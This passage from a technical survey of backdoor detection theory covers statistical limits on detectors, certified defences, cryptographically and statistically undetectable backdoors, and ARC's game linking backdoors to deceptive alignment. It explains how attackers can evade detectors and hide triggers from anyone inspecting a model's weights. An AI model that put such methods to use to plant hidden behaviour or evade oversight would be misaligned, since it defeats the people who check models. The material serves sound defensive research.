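Each data point in the example is a position in the plane with a label of +1 or −1. Points labeled +1 scatter around (1, 1), and points labeled −1 around (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The detector multiplies each position by its label, which centers all clean points on (1, 1). It then measures how far each point lies along a fixed direction, v = (0.981, 0.196). Clean points average 1.177 along v. The detector uses a standard statistical test to compare the measurements with what clean data should give.

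An attacker who knows v can reverse a point's label and move the point so that its measurement along v has the same distribution as before. Pichler and colleagues poisoned half of 150 points this way, and the trained classifier's decision boundary shifted. The test returned a p-value of 0.238, too high to raise an alarm at any sensible threshold, because clean data would look at least this unusual about 24% of the time.

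A test along the perpendicular direction would have caught the attack easily. The formula for the attack gives the averages there:

$$\text{clean: } \sqrt{2 - 1.177^2} \approx 0.78 \qquad \text{backdoored: } -0.78 - 2 = -2.78$$

The two groups are about seven standard deviations apart, so multiplying each of the 150 points by its label and plotting the results would show two separate clusters.

Pichler and colleagues answer this kind of objection with their rule against security by obscurity, which lets the attacker act after learning how the detector works. That is reasonable for a product that anyone can buy and study. In the example, though, a defender could defeat the attacker by picking the direction at random after receiving the data, or by testing both directions.

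Keeping the detector secret or having it make random choices does not help against the secret list, because the attacker draws that list without looking at the detector. The limit on the average error holds for every detector, including these, so the proof is stronger than the example that accompanies it.

### Giving the attacker fewer choices

A small alphabet makes universal detection possible for a defender who knows P₀ and has the training data. Any defender can create a small alphabet by grouping data points, for example by sorting a million possible points into 100 equal groups, and comparing 100 frequencies takes little data. But a random list of 10,000 entries puts about 100 entries into each group, give or take ten, so grouping reduces the total variation distance between clean and backdoored data from 0.99 to about 0.04. Grouping therefore helps only against backdoors that noticeably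 change the group frequencies, and relying on it means assuming that the attacker will use one of those.

Knowing the backdoor distribution also makes detection possible, and the defender doesn't have to know it exactly. Suppose the attacker must choose from a catalogue of k backdoor distributions, and the defender knows P₀ and the catalogue. For each entry, the defender picks the event whose probability differs most between that backdoor and clean data, such as "the picture contains a yellow square", and counts how often it occurs in the training set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the false positive rate and the miss rate both stay below δ if

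$$N \geq \frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}$$

With a tenth of the data poisoned, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a catalogue of a thousand backdoors requires about 1,900 training examples and a catalogue of a million requires about 3,300, so a thousandfold larger catalogue requires less than twice as much data. The attacker in Theorem 1 succeeds because the catalogue of possible secret lists is so large. If each list has 10,000 entries drawn from a million points, there are 10^60,000 possible lists.

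### Data that a clean source could never produce

If clean and backdoored data never overlap (β = 0), the bound in Theorem 1 disappears, and Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection is always possible. Their conclusion holds if the defender knows P₀, the alphabet is finite and the training set contains at least one poisoned example.

A defender with only a limited number of clean examples cannot tell which points P₀ rules out, because a picture missing from those examples may be impossible or may just not have come up yet. In the calculation with the reversed labels, the best detector still erred 49% of the time, even though no backdoored example could have been a clean one.

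Continuous data causes a different problem. Suppose each example is a number measured with unlimited precision, and the attacker again draws a long list from P₀. The chance that clean data hits a listed number exactly is zero, so the total variation distance between the two sources is 1. But every listed number is an ordinary clean value, so only a repeat could reveal the attacker, who can make repeats as rare as desired by using a longer list. Even a defender who knows P₀ can then do little better than guess. High-resolution digital files are close to continuous, though never exactly so.

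### Learning what does not belong

Theorem 3 by Pichler and colleagues connects backdoor detection to out-of-distribution detection, in which a learner sees only clean examples and must decide whether new data comes from the same source. They call the task learnable for a set of allowed attacks if the learner can come as close as desired to the best possible test given enough clean examples, with the same number being enough for every attack in the set.

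The theorem treats a whole training set as a single data point. The task is learnable exactly when a defender with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who also knows P₀ and the backdoor distribution. The proof applies the learned rule to the training set and compares its error with that of the best test for telling two known distributions apart. This mostly follows from the definition of learnability, so the theorem doesn't supply a working detector. It reduces the problem to finding which sets of attacks are learnable.

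*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, studies that question for single inputs. The basic obstacle is the same as with the dice, where you can't tell from rolls of a fair die which face a loaded one will land on most often. The paper proves that learning generally fails when clean and outside data may overlap. Even without overlap, if the possible rules are fully connected neural networks, the task is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

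Fang and colleagues' second way around the impossibility result is to allow only a finite number of clean distributions, since developers work with a handful of known datasets. The task is then learnable exactly when each clean distribution has a single rule that is close to the best both on clean data and on every outside source that might accompany it. In the dice example, no rule meets this condition, because a fair die can also land on six. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

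Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition. They let the number of clean examples depend on the clean distribution, so the learner can keep collecting until it has enough. The table gives their results for data in two or more dimensions, both with this relaxation and with the number of examples fixed in advance.

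| Assumption | Number may depend on the clean data | Number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and outside data don't overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Learnable | Learnable if the clean data lies in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Learnable | Learnable if the clean data lies in a region of limited size |
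| They don't overlap, and the clean data fills a region without dents or holes | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, and the clean data has a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

When clean and outside data are a known distance apart, the learner accepts any input within that distance of a clean example and flags everything else. It never misses outside data, and its false positives become rarer as clean examples fill the region.

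Filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a region ten times as wide as the known distance contains about 10^784 separate cells. The method is practical only if real pictures occupy a tiny part of that space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and test benchmarks have such favourable properties. An attacker who knows the required distance can still stay within it, for example by using a very faint trigger.

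### Certificates for small triggers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. One way to obtain certificates is randomized smoothing, which masks the trigger with noise. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a defender who adds random noise to the training data and to the input. Many networks, each trained on a different noisy copy of the data, then vote on the answer.

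Total variation distance explains why this works and where it stops working. If a trigger shifts a picture by half the standard deviation of the noise, the noisy versions of the clean and triggered pictures have a total variation distance of about 0.20. A correct label that wins 80% of the votes on the clean picture then keeps at least 60% on the triggered one, so the trigger fails.

In the training data, the noise has to mask all the poisoned examples at once. Distances in separate directions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a hundred shifts of this size add up to ten times a single shift. The total variation distance between the two noisy training sets is then about 0.99, so the vote provides almost no guarantee.

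The 2020 study itself found that the method had limited effectiveness. *RAB* (2020) extended the approach and provided certificates for several image datasets and a set of spam records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that the largest certificate in an early version of *RAB* covered a total distortion of two pixels across 13,007 training images.

Pichler and colleagues point out that smoothing covers only very small, faint triggers, and they take their theorem as the reason no certified defence can stop a capable attacker in general. The theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns only deciding whether an attack has taken place, and a defence can keep an attack from working without deciding that.

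### Certificates for a limited number of poisoned examples

Levine and Feizi assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples but allow the attacker to alter each one in any way. The defender divides the training data into many parts, trains one network on each part, and lets the networks vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example affects only one network.

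Suppose 1,200 networks vote on a photograph, with 900 votes for "stop" and 200 for "speed limit". Inserting or removing one example can switch at most one network from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 700 by two votes. So the attacker needs at least 350 insertions or removals to change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

The table gives the number of changes against which Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test pictures.

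| Dataset | Training examples | Parts | Certified changes | Share of the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 0.75% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 0.05% | 89.2% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.02% | 70.2% |

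More parts allow larger certificates, but each network learns from fewer examples, so accuracy falls. None of these certificates reaches the 1% that Khaddaj and colleagues give as a typical share of poisoned examples.

For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also assumes that the trigger doesn't already work on cleanly trained models, because the certificate only guarantees that a triggered picture gets the same answer as it would from networks trained without the poison. A sticker that covered the whole stop sign would fool those networks without any poisoning.

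Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a small model, each on 100 of 50,000 examples of how to call software tools. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But on a single GPU, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

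These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning, because all the copies start from the same pretrained model and would share any backdoor in it. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. In a separate experiment, they let an attacker alter 10% of the data used to train models on human preferences, far more than a certificate could cover. Dividing the data among twenty copies lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 48.9% to 5.7%. They measured this for one known attack, so a different attack might do better.

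Both kinds of defence require the defender to control the training. They are of no use to a customer who receives a finished model.

### A certified detector for finished models

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers such a customer a certificate for model detection. Its detector takes one clean picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records the labels the model gives. In a clean model with four classes, each picture mostly keeps its own label, so each label gets about a quarter of the total. In a backdoored model, a small trigger that also works under noise leaves a region near every picture where the model gives the attacker's label, so that label's share rises. The detector raises an alarm if the highest share is unusually large compared with the highest shares in models the defender has trained on clean data.

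Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector catches a backdoor whenever

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any test picture, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the alarm threshold. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered picture that still get the attacker's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ up to 1.90. If π is only 0.60, the limit falls to 0.51.

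In tests with random triggers no larger than 0.75, the detector caught every backdoor in the traffic-sign models, and the guarantee covered 98% of them. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset, it caught 72% and the guarantee covered 40%, with a false positive rate of 10%. The *BadNets* square changes the picture much more than these random triggers do. The detector caught up to 90% of the traffic-sign models backdoored with it, but the guarantee covered at most 15%.

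An attacker who knows the formula can escape the guarantee by choosing a larger trigger or one that noise destroys. Xiang and colleagues tested an attack that slightly warps the picture, which their detector cannot catch, and found that adding a little noise to the inputs quickly disables it. They hope that with future defences, every trigger will be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. No one has yet proved this. Their guarantee also excludes backdoors with several triggers or several target labels.

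### Why clean data can limit false alarms but not misses

Xiang and colleagues note that a detection guarantee is worthless without a limit on false positives. The false positive rate depends only on how the detector behaves on clean data, which the defender has.

Suppose an input detector scores each input for suspiciousness. The defender scores 999 clean inputs and then receives a new one. If the new input is also clean and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top fifty. A defender who flags a new input only when it ranks in the top fifty therefore has a false positive rate of 5%, whatever the score measures and whatever the attacker does. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

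Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a stricter version that takes account of an unlucky choice of clean inputs. To keep the false positive rate below α with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the defender sets the threshold so that the share of the n clean scores below it is

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

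With 1,000 clean inputs and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043, so the method cannot guarantee any rate below 4.3%. To guarantee a rate of 5%, it needs a threshold that only about seven of the 1,000 inputs exceed. For detecting poisoned training examples, *RPP* (2026) proves a similar bound of α + 1/(n + 1).

The 5% limit on false positives does not determine how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. A detector that ignored the input and assigned scores at random would still meet the limit, but it would catch only 5% of triggered inputs, so its error probability would be one half, the same as guessing. The miss rate depends on how triggered inputs score, and clean data contains no information about that. Xian and colleagues state that nobody can prove a detection rate without an assumption about the backdoor distribution.

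One way to avoid the impossibility result is to assume that clean data follows a normal distribution, that the classifier is linear, and that the trigger adds the same vector, of known length, to every input. Under these assumptions, only one trigger fits any given backdoored model. The defender can calculate that trigger from the model and use the best possible test, which compares how probable the input is with and without the trigger.

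Real networks don't meet these assumptions, so the practical version measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of clean inputs. Xian and colleagues tested it on ten image attacks. On CIFAR-10, a triggered input got a more suspicious score than a clean one at least 92% of the time. On traffic signs, the figure was 71% for the hardest attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The false positive rate stayed within the guaranteed limit throughout.

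Defenders can add the same limit to almost any existing detector. *IDEA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, added conformal thresholds to six earlier input detectors that had no such guarantee when first published. The limit holds only while clean inputs come from the same source as the clean examples. If a car gets a new camera or drives into snow, the defender has to collect clean pictures again.

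## Backdoors that computation cannot find

The attack in the proof of Theorem 1 probably does the customer no harm, so the theorem leaves open whether a backdoor that works can also escape every detector. In 2022, cryptographers had already constructed a backdoor that gives its owner control over the model, and proved that finding it would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. For one kind of backdoor, a 2026 result shows that even unlimited computing time wouldn't help.

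### A loan classifier with a secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company later sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier on as many past applications as it likes, but none will happen to contain the right digits.

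In their definition, an honest training algorithm returns a model, and a dishonest one returns a model together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can take an input and compute a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest trainer's models from the honest trainer's. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For every efficient detector D, the definition requires

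$$\bigl|\Pr[D \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[D \text{ flags an honest model}]\bigr| \;\leq\; \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. The term negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

If D could be any detector, the largest value of the left side would be the total variation distance between the two kinds of model, and the definition would require that distance to be near zero. Instead, the definition requires the left side to be near zero only for detectors that finish in a reasonable time. Such a detector has an error probability of almost exactly one half.

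### What queries cannot reveal

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access.

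The proof uses a backdoored model that gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find a difference by submitting inputs, a detector would have to forge a valid signature. The proof assumes that efficient forgery is impossible, so an efficient detector gets the same answers from both models. Accuracy tests give the same results for both models for the same reason.

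A simpler version of the backdoor uses a secret of n random bits instead of a signature, so any given input activates it with probability 2^−n. If n is 128, a tester who had tried a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of activating it.

Signatures also benefit the attacker because other people can't make a new triggered input, even after seeing many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. If the bank caught a hundred fraudulent applications, it could not use them to create another that triggers the backdoor.

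This guarantee covers every efficient detector that works by querying the model, including the certified detector by Xiang and colleagues, which records the labels a model gives to noisy pictures. Their certificate is consistent with the guarantee because it applies only to triggers that still work under noise. In the basic signature scheme, noise that alters the signature disables the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone with white-box access, who can read the model's weights. A customer who found the check there would know that something was wrong and could use it to recognise triggered inputs, since checking a signature takes only the public key.

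### Weights that look random

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem for a narrower class of models. In a random-feature model, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. One popular version, random Fourier features, draws the fixed weights from a normal distribution and applies a cosine to the first layer's output. For this version, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

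The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Earlier work found a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction, and proved that telling it from a true normal distribution is as hard as the lattice problems. The backdoored model's first layer is drawn from a distribution of this kind, and the secret direction is the backdoor's key.

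If someone had an efficient detector for these backdoors, they could use it to solve the lattice problem. They could take a set of numbers of unknown origin, use them as a first layer, train the final layer as usual, and run the detector on the result. The detector's output would reveal which distribution the numbers came from, which would solve the problem. This argument applies to every efficient detection method, including those nobody has invented yet.

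The weights still contain evidence of the backdoor, however, and a defender with unlimited computing power could in principle find it by searching all possible directions for the one that shows the regularity. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because the same change activates it on every input. An investigator who has one input both before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version and add the difference to any other input.

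Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They assume that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large random network of people.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though much of modern security depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and post-quantum cryptography is built on lattice problems, so the findings do not undermine the white-box theorem. The black-box theorem assumes even less because it works with almost any signature scheme, so an attacker whose scheme was broken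 could switch to another.

### Proof of honest training

A suspicious bank might demand evidence about how the model was trained. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computer ran a given program on given data, so the bank could require proof that the model was trained with the agreed algorithm on the bank's own loan records.

The trainer in the white-box theorem would pass, because they cheat only in choosing the random numbers that go into the first layer. Making the trainer disclose those numbers afterwards doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly chosen ones.

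The bank has to take control of the randomness away from the trainer. It can supply the random numbers itself, require a proof that the trainer drew them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing the proofs takes considerably more work than the training, and that the method suits only a customer who wants to rent computers and can specify everything else. A bank that hires the company for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

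Tests for robustness have the same weakness as tests for accuracy. Suppose a dishonest trainer can undetectably backdoor a training algorithm whose models have no adversarial examples. The backdoored models then have an adversarial example close to every input, but they still pass any efficient test that the robust models pass, because no efficient test can tell the two apart.

### When unlimited computing power does not help

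Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove the restriction to efficient detectors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that, for certain deep networks, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, even when the detector can see every weight. No detector can therefore reliably tell them apart, however much computation it uses.

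The networks have to meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses the input, turning n numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much. A small change going into them can't become a huge one, and a large change can't vanish.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

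The key to this backdoor is a change that the owner can make to any input. It alters every pixel, producing an input far from the original, but the model's output stays almost exactly the same. In the traffic-sign network, by contrast, the backdoor turns "stop" into "speed limit". Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use their backdoor to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. The owner of a model could also use it harmlessly, to prove who trained the model.

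Such changes exist because a layer that turns many numbers into few must lose information. Among the 2^n ways of moving each pixel up or down by one step, some have effects that almost cancel out by chance. This is also true of honestly generated matrices. Under the same kind of lattice assumption as before, nobody can efficiently find such a change by studying a finished matrix, but a trainer who generates the matrix and the change together knows one from the start. A backdoored model therefore differs from an honestly trained one mainly in what its trainer knows, which inspecting the weights cannot reveal.

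One small trace remains. Generating the two together slightly favours matrices that have unusually many of these changes. Most of the proof goes into showing that the number varies little from one matrix to the next, so that the bias is small. The later layers then go through ordinary training, which by the data processing inequality cannot increase the distance. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, Theorem 7 in their work gives

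$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{honest}, \text{backdoored}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{\,n/m}}{D\sqrt{nm}}$$

D measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. The strength is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference the key's owner gets when using the key. A strength of a million means that the outputs for the owner's pairs are at least a million times closer together than those for the best pair an efficient outsider can find. Of the two bounds, only the one on the strength needs a cryptographic assumption.

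### What a distance of 0.05 means for a detector

If the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is 0.05, the rule for the best possible test gives

$$\text{error probability} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) = 47.5\%$$

The limit applies even to a defender who knows both distributions exactly, as in Lemma 1, and so knows everything about the attacker's method except the key. A detector that flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 10% of backdoored ones.

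By the rough formula, a distance of 0.05 requires n to be 400 times m. A colour picture of 365 by 365 pixels has about 400,000 numbers, so the first layer would have to compress it to 1,000 numbers in a single random step. The strength would be around 10^116 divided by D. Even if D were ten billion, the strength would be around 10^106, which is still an enormous advantage for the owner.

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the distance can't be much smaller than their bound. A defender can add up the squares of all the first-layer weights, and the total tends to be slightly lower in backdoored models. This is nearly useless for judging a single model, but evidence accumulates over many models. Suppose a trainer backdoors either all or none of about 400 models, using a new key for each backdoor. If this total accounted for the whole distance of 0.05, a defender who received the models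 could tell which the trainer had done with an error of about 10%. By contrast, a computationally undetectable backdoor stays hidden from efficient detectors even when they examine many models.

Bogdanov and colleagues' experiments fall outside the range where the theorem gives useful numbers. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that is similar for similar garments. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The list for a backdoored picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original picture's list than the list for another ankle boot was. But the first layer compressed 784 numbers to 256, and for that compression the rough formula gives a distance of 0.57, which does not rule out a detector with an error of only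 21%. They left calculating the actual distance to future work.

In a separate test on single layers, the owner's key produced output differences of around 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong. The researchers think it plausible that these backdoors remain hidden from efficient detectors, but haven't proved it.

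The measure of strength also exposes a weakness in the 2022 work. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally good adversarial examples. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient outsider can find better ones than the key's owner in the lattice-based construction, so its strength is below one. The theorem still holds, and no efficient detector can tell whether a key exists, but an attacker wouldn't need the key. The criticism does not apply to the signature construction, where outsiders can't find any input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

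### Searching for a patch when the type of trigger is known

All these backdoors are exotic, and a defender might settle for ruling out a simple one, such as a patch in a known place. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard that is. The defender has all the weights of a ReLU network and knows where the patch goes, which values its pixels can take and which label the attacker wants. The question is whether

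$$\exists\, \text{patch } \tau \;\; \forall\, \text{inputs } x: \quad \text{the network gives } x \text{ with patch } \tau \text{ the label } j$$

In words, is there a patch that forces the label j on every input that carries it?

The class NP consists of questions of the form "does a solution exist?" for which a proposed solution is easy to check, though finding one is often hard, as with a Sudoku. Questions of the form "does this hold for all inputs?" belong to co-NP if a counterexample is easy to check. Certifying that a ReLU network is robust is a problem of this second kind.

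The patch question combines the two, because even if someone guesses the right patch, the defender still has to establish that it works on every input. Problems with this "exists, for all" structure form the class Σ₂ᵖ. Wurm proves that the patch question is complete for this class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in it. The proof shows that a network can encode any logical formula with two groups of switches, with the pixels of the patch acting as one group and the rest of the picture as the other. Finding a patch that always works then amounts to setting the first group so that the formula is true however the second is set.

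Therefore, no method can settle the patch question for every network with a reasonable number of calls to a perfect robustness checker, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a sequence of complexity classes) collapses, which most experts think it does not.

Restricting the type of trigger can reduce the data a defender needs to a manageable amount and still leave too many possible triggers to search. The previous section's calculation shows that a defender who has the training data and a list of possible backdoors needs surprisingly few examples. A three-by-three patch of grey pixels can take 256^9, or about 5 × 10^21, forms. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, about 10,700 training examples contain enough evidence to cover all of them. But a defender who tried the patches one after another, at a billion per second, would need about 150,000 years.

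A smaller patch shortens the search. Sixteen black-or-white pixels allow only 65,536 patches. But for each patch, the defender still has to answer a "for all inputs" question, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

These results apply to the worst case. Wurm's hard networks encode logic puzzles, and networks trained on photographs may be much easier to search. His test is also stricter than a customer would need, because it counts a patch as a backdoor only if the patch never fails. The yellow square in *BadNets* failed on some stickered stop signs, so it would not count. Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that instead checks whether any patch of a given shape reaches a chosen success rate.

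Many practical detectors use trigger inversion, which searches a model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. They usually let each pixel take any value on a continuous scale so they can improve the pattern in small steps. Wurm gives an example in which a halfway value, impossible in a real black-and-white patch, makes a clean network look backdoored. He suggests this may be one reason such detectors report triggers that nobody planted. This explanation fits black-and-white patches best, since a photograph with 256 shades can come very close to any halfway value. Whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard remains open.

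### How these results compare with the statistical theorem

| Result | What it assumes | Detectors that fail | Models covered | What the backdoor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Clean data spread over very many points | Any detector that must work against every attacker | Any, because the proof concerns the training data | Possibly nothing |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | One-way functions exist | Efficient ones with black-box access | Any | Changes the answer to any input |
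| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient ones with weights and training data | Networks with one random, untrained hidden layer | Reverses the answer to any input |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for its strength | All, apart from a small advantage | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Makes distant inputs look alike to the model |
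| Wurm | The complexity classes differ | Efficient ones that must be right about every network | ReLU networks in general | Forces one label on every input with the patch |

The attacker in Theorem 1 wins because the defender doesn't know which of many attacks to expect. Against the cryptographic backdoors, a defender can know everything about the attack except the key and still fail. So even an adversary-aware detector needs an assumption that rules out these attacks, such as that the attacker did not control the random numbers.

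The models in these results differ greatly from those in use. Deployed networks usually start from random weights and then train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor would survive such training. The 2026 networks may be deep, but they need a frozen first layer, and no later layer can compress its input. That excludes most ordinary classifiers, which have to reduce their input to a few labels, so Bogdanov and colleagues chose a model that outputs long lists of numbers.

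Two other lines of work come closer to practice, but both have limitations. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, but it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Constructions based on obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs, cover broader classes of networks and even language models, but are far too slow to use.

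All of these attackers set the weights or choose the random numbers. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoning cannot plant backdoors of this kind. Against a trainer who controls the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend defences that disable a backdoor without having to find it.

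## Checking inputs as they arrive, or removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a finished model contains a backdoor can still protect the people who use it. One way is to check, as each input arrives, whether the model's answer to it is suspect. Another is to replace the model's answers with more trustworthy ones, without deciding whether anyone has tampered with the model. Both approaches have proofs that hold even if the attacker set every weight. The proofs for checking inputs assume that the attacker cannot choose the trigger, and those for removal assume that the correct answers follow a simple kind of pattern.

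### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat input detection as a game. The models in it take n bits as input and answer 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions the model comes from, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, decides how often each input occurs in normal use and picks an original function f from the class.
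2. Chance picks the trigger from the inputs, according to those frequencies.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives, draw any number of ordinary inputs, and run the function on them. It never sees the other function. Its confidence is its probability of winning, or one minus the error probability.

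The attacker in Pichler and colleagues' proof could plant a "backdoor" that changed none of the model's outputs. In this game, f* must give a different output from f on the trigger, so a defender who can work out f's output only has to compare it with the model's.

### Why the attacker must commit first

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the order of the moves with functions that return 1 on one input and 0 on all the others. If each input is 20 bits long, there are about a million possible inputs, and we can treat them as equally likely.

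Suppose the attacker learns the trigger before choosing f. They pick the f that returns 1 on the trigger, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. Either way, they see a function that returns 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no detector can do better than guessing.

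In the real game, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger will almost certainly be an input on which f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there and nowhere else. The defender can flag every input that gets a 1, and will be wrong in about one game in a million.

The Alignment Research Center, where the four authors did this work, describes the problem more generally in its post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. An attacker who can choose any trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

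### Relearning the model to expose the trigger

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The functions with a single 1 have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can answer 1 on two inputs. Theorem 4.1 by Christiano and colleagues gives the highest confidence any detector can guarantee, with no limit on computing time:

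$$\text{best confidence} = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

The symbol Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor, but the full proof limits its size. If d is the VC dimension, some detector achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and none can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these values are above one half. For a VC dimension of 100, the limits are as follows:

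| Share of answers the attacker may change (ε) | Some detector achieves at least | No detector can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10^−4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10^−3 | 50% | 95% |
| 10^−2 | 50% | 50.5% |

A backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to catch here, because the defender already has the triggered input and can use the model's answers on other inputs to estimate what f would have output. The fewer of those answers the attacker has changed, the better the estimate. With poisoned training data the relationship was reversed, since a smaller share of poison hid the attacker better.

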